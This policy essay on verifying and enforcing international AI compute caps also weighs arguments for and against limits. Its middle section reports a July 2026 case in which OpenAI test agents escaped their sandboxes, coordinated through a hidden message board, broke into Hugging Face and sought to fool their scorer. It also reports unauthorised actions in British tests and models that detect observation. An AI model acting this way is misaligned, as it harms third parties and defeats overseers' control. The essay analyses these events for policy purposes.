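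Governments might accept this brake sooner than a cap because it would restrict little until a warning sign appeared. But some of the signs have arguably appeared already. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to interfere with the system evaluating them, as Wagman notes. Negotiators would therefore have to decide whether the brake applied from the treaty's first day. Many of the signs would also appear inside companies, where a rival government cannot see them, whereas large-scale computing leaves physical traces.

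### Why a treaty would count operations

Computing power is easier to track than anything else that goes into AI development. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up hardly any physical space. AI chips have fewer other uses and are harder to hide. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but accept limits on computing power as an available substitute.

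Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute as a measure in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and that outsiders can check how much was used. They recommended compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Regulators would then use other evidence, such as tests of the model itself, to decide what the developer must do. This argument supports licensing better than it supports a fixed cap, because a cap would allow or prohibit a training run based on compute alone.

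Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit laboratory, criticised compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too quickly, for a fixed threshold to work. Small models often outperform larger, older ones, and developers can improve models by cleaning their data or letting a finished model work longer on each question. A count of training operations doesn't capture most of these improvements. She recommended thresholds that are adjusted as the field changes, combined with other measures of risk.

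Hooker's criticism is most damaging to a law that treats small models as safe. It matters less for a cap meant to slow frontier development, because a developer with good methods can usually do even better with more compute. The MIRI draft also closes some loopholes by counting training after the first stage, and by converting between number formats so that a developer cannot lower its total by using less precise arithmetic. It does not count the computing a finished model uses to answer questions.

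### How quickly a cap wears out

Let r be the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. After t years, a developer needs only 1/rᵗ of the original amount. Suppose a treaty sets a cap 100 times below today's largest runs, for example at 10²⁴ operations when the largest use 10²⁶. A developer that obeys the cap can match today's best models once rᵗ reaches 100:

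t = ln(100) / ln(r)

| Yearly efficiency gain (r) | Years until a capped run matches today's largest | Yearly cut in the cap needed to prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 67% |
| 6 | 2.6 | 83% |
| 16 | 1.7 | 94% |

Scher and colleagues use an r of 3, taken from Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Its plausible range was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to an r between about 5.3 and 1.8. If r were 1.8, the cap would last almost eight years.

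The values of 6 and 16 are above that range and illustrate what would happen if AI sped up research. Progress would have to be about 1.6 times as fast as at r = 3 to reach 6, and 2.5 times as fast to reach 16. METR's estimate of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, includes both speedups. But METR measured how quickly the company's models improved overall, not training efficiency alone, so its estimate makes the higher values plausible but doesn't confirm them.

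Progress can also be sudden. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A similar invention could make a cap far too generous before negotiators had time to meet.

To hold models at a constant level of capability, governments would have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient. If the computation needed to reach that level fell by a factor of three each year (r = 3), a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²² in 4.2 years. Sixteen H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in a week, so inspectors would be searching for machines that fit in a single rack.

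The MIRI draft makes such cuts difficult. The head of its technical body could lower the cap in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If either refused, the old cap would return, and it would restrict AI development less as training methods improved. A treaty could avoid this by including yearly cuts in its text and requiring a vote to suspend them.

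The research ban would help by lowering r. If it halved the speed of progress, r would fall from 3 to about 1.7 and the cap would last about eight years. The cap would probably slow research somewhat too, because researchers need computing power to test new methods.

Even a weakening cap would delay the most advanced models. By the time a developer under the cap had caught up with today's models, laboratories without a cap would have moved far ahead. Baker and colleagues think that governments probably cannot prevent any particular capability forever. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

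### What inspectors would have to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers described their declared runs truthfully, that those runs obeyed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst, so even perfect monitoring of known sites does little to prevent cheating if the country can hide another.

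One recommendation is to use several independent methods for each verification task. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, a violation would escape all three one time in eight. But failures often have a common cause, such as a government that controls both the building and the staff, so the real chance of escaping would be higher.

#### Chip supply records

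Governments could start by checking chip sales, because so few companies make the essential parts. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine that TSMC needs. Governments could demand sales records from the last few years and compare them with the chips that owners declare.

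In *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Wasil, Reed and colleagues also suggest checking customs data and bank records, which could reveal unexplained imports or large purchases. Governments already use both to track weapons exports and money laundering, so these checks need no new technology. The records are least reliable for smuggled chips and chips that China makes itself.

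#### Power use and satellite images

An H100 draws about 700 watts, almost all of which turns into heat. A large site therefore needs visible power lines and cooling equipment, and shows up on infrared images. The table below uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time and of how easy each size of cluster would be to find. Its power figures exclude cooling.

| H100s in the cluster | Power for the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | How easy to find |
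|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 4 months | May be quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Challenging |

The smallest clusters are the hardest to find, but they also train the most slowly. If a government hid 100 chips, other governments would have about four months to find them before a training run reached the cap. At a site with 100,000 chips, inspectors who arrived a day after an alert would be too late, so they would have to monitor the site continuously.

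An image can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing. Wasil and colleagues suggest roughly estimating the number of computing operations from a site's energy use. They warn that this may reveal only large violations, and that governments can disguise sites or spread the work across several smaller ones.

#### Inspections

Many of the ideal technical tools for checking a cap are not yet feasible, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) acknowledge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but inspectors can often use physical access to data centres instead. For example, they could require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a company could still serve its customers but would struggle to train a large model.

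Inspectors could check permitted training by repeating parts of it. The developer would save copies of its model at intervals and declare the code and data it used. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, retrain from the copy saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the copy saved at the end. A mismatch would suggest that the developer had lied about the run. Baker and colleagues caution that a developer might be able to fake results that pass this check, and that researchers still need to develop tests to catch them.

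Inspectors would also have to account for all the other work at the site. They could estimate the total number of operations from power readings, subtract the declared work and investigate any large remainder. But at the speeds in the table, 10,000 H100s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in a month, so a 5% error in the estimate would exceed 10²⁴ operations, enough to hide a run that broke the MIRI cap.

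A cap higher than the MIRI limit would be easier to verify. Baker and colleagues designed their verification methods for work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100 chips running for two months perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times that limit.

Companies and armed forces would worry that inspectors might steal their secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest running the tests on a separate computer cluster that both sides help protect. The inspectors would supply and operate the machines, and the inspected country would control what left the building, so that little more than the test verdict got out.

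#### Hardware that reports on itself

Chips could also record their own work and sign the record with a secret key, which would give inspectors the clearest view. Some of the necessary features already exist. Several chip designers have built or announced a function that lets two parties run a test together without seeing each other's data, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it with Anthropic. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions could withstand an attack by a determined government, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security chip.

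Separate devices attached to the chips could measure their power use or copy some of the data passing between chips. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing data centres and design them purely for security. An accurate system might need one device for every chip, which would mean several million in total.

Estimates of how long it would take to develop and install on-chip controls are uncertain. A 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that controls able to resist skilled states trying to cheat in secret would take two to five years to develop. Less secure versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues, who rely on that report, saw no significant progress by November 2025, so they counted the two to five years from then and arrived at late 2027 to late 2030. Companies would then need perhaps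 one to four more years to install the new chips or adapt old ones.

Funders have spent very little on this compared with what installation could cost. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices, and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. They calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

#### Whistleblowers and interviews

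Governments could set up whistleblower programmes almost immediately. The more people a secret project needs, the more likely it is that one of them will talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 on Google's list for its Gemini models, and those lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain data centres. The MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and cancel any contract that forbids them to speak. Wasil and colleagues suggest cash rewards like those the American financial regulator pays, which are 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.

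A determined government could keep its staff from contacting inspectors, so the treaty would have to require regular in-person interviews. Nobody knows how well this would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. It will work less well as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

### Enforcing a cap

Detection deters a government only if the government expects consequences. Early evidence will often be ambiguous, such as an unexplained gap in a site's power readings. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then move to a focused investigation, closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the site. If a serious violation is clear, other countries could impose sanctions, withdraw security guarantees or stop sharing the benefits of AI.

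Denying a country chips is more targeted than general sanctions and would work well against countries that cannot make their own, but it works slowly. AI chips typically last a few years, so cutting off supplies would stop a country from building up its capacity but not from using the chips it already has. A country with 100,000 of them can break a cap of 10²⁴ operations in an afternoon.

Faster enforcement would have to act on the chips already installed. These chips could require a licence that expires unless inspectors renew it, or contain a switch that lets the United States and China disable each other's clusters. Scher and colleagues mention the switch but leave it out of their draft. A foreign power could also use such a switch to threaten hospitals and banks that had come to depend on AI, so Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve each use of it.

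Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed. If one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first covertly, then with open cyberattacks and finally by bombing data centres. A government that expected this would not seek such a lead. The three argued that the great powers are already in roughly this position, without any treaty.

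However, deterrence would fail if rivals noticed the danger too late. They can photograph a data centre, but the decisive step might be a new training method or a model that a company uses only internally. They might also misread the evidence and start a war over an ordinary product.

Sabotage might also gain only a few months, since the researchers would still have their knowledge and could keep copies of the model elsewhere. Governments that feared an attack would have a reason to hide and scatter their chips, which would make verification harder. The nuclear comparison is also flawed, because a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas this strategy requires a government to strike first, against a rival that has attacked nobody and may have nuclear weapons.

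Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed that governments state in advance how they would escalate, and that they build data centres far from cities. These steps could reduce misunderstandings and deaths, but they don't define what counts as coming too close to dominance. A compute cap would give governments a clearer limit, because inspectors can at least estimate whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. If the United States or China exceeded the cap and ignored sanctions, the other would still have to choose between attacking a nuclear power and letting the run continue.

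## Would limits protect humanity?

A treaty that could end in an attack on a nuclear power makes sense only if it prevents an enormous danger. Supporters of limits believe it would, and their argument rests on four premises:

- Advanced AI may escape human control, or help people carry out attacks that kill very large numbers.
- The harm could be permanent and could reach everyone.
- Safety methods are not improving fast enough to prevent it.
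- If a limit bought extra time, people would use that time to reduce the danger.

The case for limits depends on all four claims being true. Someone who accepted only the claim about danger could still conclude that governments should spend more on safety research and let development continue. The events of 2026 made loss of control much more believable. Supporters of limits have done least to show that anyone would use the extra time well.

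### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and had lowered its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped through an internal service for downloading software packages. They also used that service to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

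The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They searched other companies' systems for answers, and from 10 July they used leaked passwords and previously unknown security flaws to get into Hugging Face. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 1,200 agents used the message board in one week and 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours of starting, the agents had found a way to cheat on the whole test. But they had read a paper about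 the test and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for cheating, and the hacking didn't raise the agents' scores.

No human told the agents to do any of this, and ignorance of the rules does not explain it. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then continued because the attack served its goal. When another agent hesitated over running code on Hugging Face's systems, a third posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

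OpenAI's own supervision also failed. An internal team saw activity on the message board in late May, but the managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know what it meant. Engineers then wiped the board by accident while repairing the service, and agents had rebuilt it by 8 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or did not act on.

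However, the attack fell far short of a permanent loss of control. OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the parameters of the model mainly responsible. Greenblatt writes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though many of them practised faking records to fool the scorer. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI claims in its technical report that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack, but the outside investigators could not confirm this because they had agreed not to examine the safeguards.

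One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one we get. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task. That is probably right, but it is not reassuring, because safety researchers have long predicted that an agent with almost any goal would seek access, information and resources, which help with nearly everything. They call this instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering passwords and access for the group.

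A single incident, caused mainly by one experimental model, cannot show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI says that complex cheating increased during one of the model's training runs and that the training then reinforced it. If so, better training might prevent a repeat. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish whether specific training runs caused the behaviour and whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

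### A second case, from British tests

In August 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published separate results from 122 runs testing the hacking skills of seven frontier models. The main figures come second-hand from *Entity*, an entry on a personal wiki, so they deserve some caution. In ten of the runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

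These results make it harder to blame the July attack on one company's mistakes. They also suggest that the behaviour depends partly on how a developer trains a model, since most of the models stayed within bounds. That would favour better training over a halt. But if the institute divided its runs evenly, each model had only about 17. A model that misbehaves in one run out of six would have about a 5% chance of completing 17 runs without a violation, so a clean record in a test this short is weak evidence of safety.

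### Attacks that people carry out with AI

AI could also cause mass deaths while obeying its user perfectly. The danger is easiest to measure in cybersecurity. The British institute found that the length of hacking task AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. British officials believe attackers used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions in November. The attack was serious and took some services offline, but it was nowhere near a mass-casualty event.

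Biological weapons could kill far more people, but the UN's scientific panel found that AI's contribution to that risk is poorly understood. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon, though it had not established that the model could.

Limits on development do less to prevent the use of AI in weapon design than supporters often assume. A cap could stop new models from being better at designing weapons, but existing models would remain in use. If one of those can already help an attacker build a weapon, governments need to control access to the model and to the weapon's materials.

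### Could the harm be permanent?

Governments usually write safety rules after accidents. They made aviation safer this way because people could learn from each crash. Nobody could learn from human extinction or a permanent loss of power to machines, which is the main reason supporters of limits want to act before they have proof.

A pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people without doing permanent harm to everyone, because survivors could rebuild. To do permanent harm on that scale, AI would probably have to keep people from correcting the problem. According to City AM's *No10*, British government scientists wrote in 2023 that the evidence was insufficient to rule out an existential threat from AI. But they called one "highly unlikely", because an AI system would have to outpace the measures against it and be able to avoid being switched off.

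In 2026 OpenAI's agents outpaced the measures against them for weeks, but they did not avoid being switched off. To avoid that, a system might have to copy itself to computers its developer does not control, or become so important to the economy that turning it off would do too much harm. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, expects some severe hacking incidents in 2027, possibly including AI worms that copy themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Such worms would bring AI systems closer to avoiding shutdown, though network operators have removed ordinary worms before.

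### What AI researchers expect

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. They asked different groups how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording the rest of the question differently for each group.

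| What the question named as the cause | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. The answers are also inconsistent. The group asked about loss of control gave twice the median of the group asked about all the ways AI could destroy humanity, even though loss of control is only one of them. Many respondents had probably never worked out a firm estimate. Only about 15% of the people invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Respondents were experts at building AI, which does not make them good at predicting its effects on society. The survey is three years old and predates agents like those of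 2026.

Some experts have not heard the arguments they are implicitly judging. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those least familiar with safety concepts tended to be the least concerned. The sample was small, and people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety, so the survey does not show that learning about it causes concern.

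People with a record of accurate forecasting gave much lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought such "superforecasters" together with subject experts for a tournament on existential risks. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. But both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would improve. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance of that happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups may have thought extinction less likely partly because they expected slower progress.

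Individual insiders can be far more pessimistic. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade, and that "we do not yet have a plan" to align superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. He knows the systems well, but he chose his career because of this worry, and his figure, like the others, is not a measurement.

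Surveys can't settle the size of the risk, because there are no past human extinctions to count, but they make it hard to dismiss the danger as a fringe concern. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, multiplied by about 8.2 billion people, comes to about 31 million expected deaths.

### Are safety methods keeping up?

On 29 November 2026, the directors of the AI Security Institute, which tests AI for the British government, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". Burnham published the letter the next day and cited it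 to make the case for his Manchester Compact. The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* carries these passages and the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain".

The directors were most concerned about AI helping to build its successors. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes their evidence. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher now manages agents that do the equivalent of almost six eight-hour workdays each day, up from about half a workday at the start of the year. Neither figure measures how much AI speeds up the development of better models, and Anthropic has not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing one.

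The directors think partial automation is already dangerous. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to let other AI systems do the checking. A fault those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn about a new ability late.

The letter acknowledges its weaknesses, including uncertainty about when AI research will speed up and by how much. Shortages of chips and training data could slow it, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the letter's data comes from the developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to make companies share models. The letter is best treated as an informed official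 warning rather than a forecast with a known margin of error.

Some safety methods are improving quickly. In 2025 the institute compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed about 40 times as long to get around the newer model's safeguards against biological misuse. They still succeeded, as they had with every model they had tested. These safeguards are meant to stop people from misusing a model. Keeping control of a model that breaks its instructions is a separate problem, and the July attack showed that the methods for doing so are still immature.

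### Would anyone use the extra time?

A pause by itself does not make a model safer, but companies sometimes use a delay for safety work. OpenAI used the weeks after the July attack to isolate its tests better and to expand the monitoring of its models' reasoning. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safety, Associated Press reported. But both delays were short, and the companies themselves chose what to fix. Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, campaigners had condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

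During a longer halt, companies would have a strong incentive to prepare for its end. They could work on more efficient training methods and order more chips. Suppose a one-year halt stops only large training runs. If methods become three times as efficient and the largest developer doubles its stock of chips, its first run after the halt could be equivalent to using six times the compute of its last run before it. Much of the progress that the halt prevented would then arrive all at once.

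Some problems may also take longer to solve than any pause would allow. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field argues that more careful pacing alone will not limit the long-term danger enough. He writes that models are becoming so good at recognising when they are being watched that tests can no longer reveal how they would behave unwatched, and that future experiments "will tell us almost nothing new" about this. That goes too far, since investigators learned a great deal in July from agents that wrote their reasoning down. But if he is even partly right, another year of testing could produce reassuring results without making models much safer.

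### Why humanity's interest differs from a company's

Everyone at an AI company would die in a catastrophe that killed everyone, but they would bear only a tiny share of the loss, so concern for their own lives may not make them careful enough. If launching a new model carried a one in 10,000 chance of human extinction, each employee would face roughly an American's yearly risk of dying on the road, which many people would accept for a fortune, while the expected number of deaths worldwide would be about 820,000. The company's shareholders would get most of the profit, and no court could make them pay for the damage afterwards.

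Governments face a milder version of this problem. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so a president who counted only American lives would ignore about 96% of the deaths. In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett explained why countries provide too little protection against shared dangers. For some dangers, everyone's safety depends on the least careful country. AI may be one of these dangers, because one uncontrolled system could harm people everywhere, however careful other developers were. This supports common rules, although rules that leave out a capable developer may help it catch up.

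Common rules would also correct for honest mistakes. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper of that name. Suppose ten laboratories each estimate how dangerous a model is, some too high and some too low, and any one of them can go ahead alone. The laboratory that most underestimates the danger will then decide for everyone, even if it is neither greedy nor reckless.

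Future generations are in an even weaker position, since they cannot vote, sue or buy shares. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war killing everyone would be far worse than one killing 99% of people, because it would also prevent later generations from existing. Some philosophers reply that people who never exist cannot be harmed. The case for limits does not depend on this dispute, because extinction would also kill everyone now alive. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) bases its case for a ban mainly on what a government owes its present citizens.

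Supporters also object that nobody asked the people at risk. Coxon called the race to superintelligence "gambling with our lives". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, told The Times that if people don't control their own civilisation, "we have no say in whether we continue to exist". The Independent quoted his remarks in its 2023 article *AI pioneer warns UK is failing to protect against ‘existential threat’*.

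A rule that nobody may expose others to danger without their consent would prohibit cars and power stations. It would also prohibit many limits on AI, because patients waiting for a cure have not agreed to a delay. A more workable version of the argument is that an accountable public authority should decide how much danger is acceptable, as it does for other hazards. Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that nobody should have to bear an imposed industrial risk of death above about one in 10,000 a year. Hubinger's estimate works out at more than 1% a year, over 100 times that limit. Even if he exaggerates tenfold, the risk is too high for private companies to accept on everyone's behalf.

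The same argument applies to those who impose a limit. If only the United States and China can decide when a worldwide cap ends, as in the MIRI draft, most of the people the cap affects will have no say in that decision either.

### The case for treating AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the idea that AI is likely to escape control suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory can invent a new method quickly, but businesses take years to build products with it and reorganise their work around them. Hospitals and power companies move especially slowly because mistakes there can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to see problems while AI still controls little of importance.

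They also think people can control a model without giving it perfect goals. Engineers already build safe systems from parts they do not trust. They restrict what each part can access, monitor it, and add switches that cut it off when something goes wrong. A company can do the same with an AI agent whose goals it cannot verify.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend countering misuse by defending its targets. Making a model safer has limited effect, because a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. Email filters can stop a phishing message whoever wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should fund such defences, require companies to report incidents and help institutions recover from attacks. They call this approach resilience and argue that it is useful whether AI progress is fast or slow.

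They think restricting development could make things worse. Training gets cheaper every year, so a government would need ever more intrusive surveillance to keep a capability from spreading. If only a few licensed companies could build advanced models, everyone would depend on those companies and could be affected by a single flaw. Scher and colleagues share the worry about surveillance, which is why their draft treaty also restricts research.

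The July attack provides evidence for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend better isolation, tighter permissions and faster monitoring, which would probably have prevented it. But the agents did the damage before any customer had adopted the model. Slow adoption protects people from products, but not from a model that acts from inside its developer's own network or mainly helps to build the next model.

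Resilience also has limits, since it works best when damage comes gradually and defenders can repair it. A hospital can restore its computers from backups, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and nobody can recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that extinction is too speculative to justify drastic measures that are certain to do some harm. They argue that estimates of its probability have no sound basis, because there are no comparable cases and no accepted theory to calculate it from. That is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but not to dismiss the danger, since a probability nobody can calculate may not be small.

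Later in 2025 the two found some agreement with the *AI 2027* team, whose widely read scenario describes AI that improves itself rapidly and escapes control. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published by the magazine Asterisk, both sides agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that alignment remains unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret surge in AI capability inside a company. They still disagree, mainly about how soon such systems could arrive and how quickly they would take effect. The case for relying on resilience alone will weaken if the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues, and strengthen if AI's results in real research keep lagging behind its benchmark scores.

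### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic has long defended its work on frontier models as necessary for safety. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that many serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If so, a cap would leave researchers with models too weak to show those problems.

The July attack partly supports this. An experimental model more persistent than its predecessors did most of the hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. If OpenAI had not trained the new model, nobody would have seen hundreds of agents organise themselves in this way. But researchers learned this only because the agents broke into another company's systems, and learning the same thing from a still more capable model could do much more harm.

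Researchers also have plenty left to study in existing models. Six days of work on one week's activity produced findings that nobody had predicted in detail, and questions about what caused that activity remain open. If larger models were halted, researchers would still have these transcripts and models, but they could not check whether a method that works today still works on the next generation. This is a reason to let capability rise in steps, with enough time to study each model before training a stronger one. It does not justify a race, because competing companies move on to the next model before they have understood the last.

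### When a limit lowers the risk

A limit reduces the total danger only if people learn to control a system before they build it. Safety research therefore has to continue during the limit, with money, computing power and access to current models, while work on making models more capable slows. Governments could require this, for example by making companies use a fixed share of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. Without this requirement, companies would probably use much of the time to prepare to resume capability work.

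A limit must also cover models that companies keep internal, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack. The limit would have to apply from the start of training, or at least from the first internal use.

The condition for ending a limit matters as much as its length. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have ended that autumn, long before anyone could study agents like those of 2026. A condition based on evidence, such as showing that monitors reliably catch agents that break their instructions, would keep a limit in place until somebody had solved the problem. Regulators would need tests that models cannot recognise, which the UN's panel doubts they have. If regulators lifted the limit because of a test that models can fool, the danger would return while they wrongly believed it was gone.

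Where these conditions are missing, a limit mostly postpones the danger. The same happens if a capable developer stays outside the rules, or if chips accumulate and training methods improve until the limit no longer restricts much. Postponement still has some value because people live longer before facing the danger, software companies can repair flaws that AI has already found, and governments can build the inspection systems they lack. Those gains last only if governments finish the work before the limit fails.

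## What does delay cost?

A limit that works also postpones whatever good the restricted models would have done. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, most from age-related and other medical conditions. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, then during each year of delay people would die who could have been saved. This is the strongest moral argument against limits, but it relies on forecasts, because the benefits researchers have measured so far are much smaller.

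### What AI has delivered so far

Some of the best medical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers led by the radiologist Kristina Lång randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. In 2025 the team reported that screening with AI detected 29% more cancers and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Results published in January 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which the scans may have missed. These occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, so the trial showed that AI was no worse by this measure, but it has not shown that AI screening saves lives.

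AI has had mixed results in drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and design a molecule against it. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in 12 weeks among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres among those on a placebo. Only 18 people received that dose, so the result needs to be tested in a larger trial. Also in 2025, Recursion, another company that uses AI to find drugs, dropped its treatment for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

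AI has made clearer progress where a computer can check the answer. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers in 48 steps, one fewer than with the method mathematicians had used since 1969. It also found a way of scheduling work that freed 0.7% of Google's computing power. Both are real discoveries, though neither directly cures disease.

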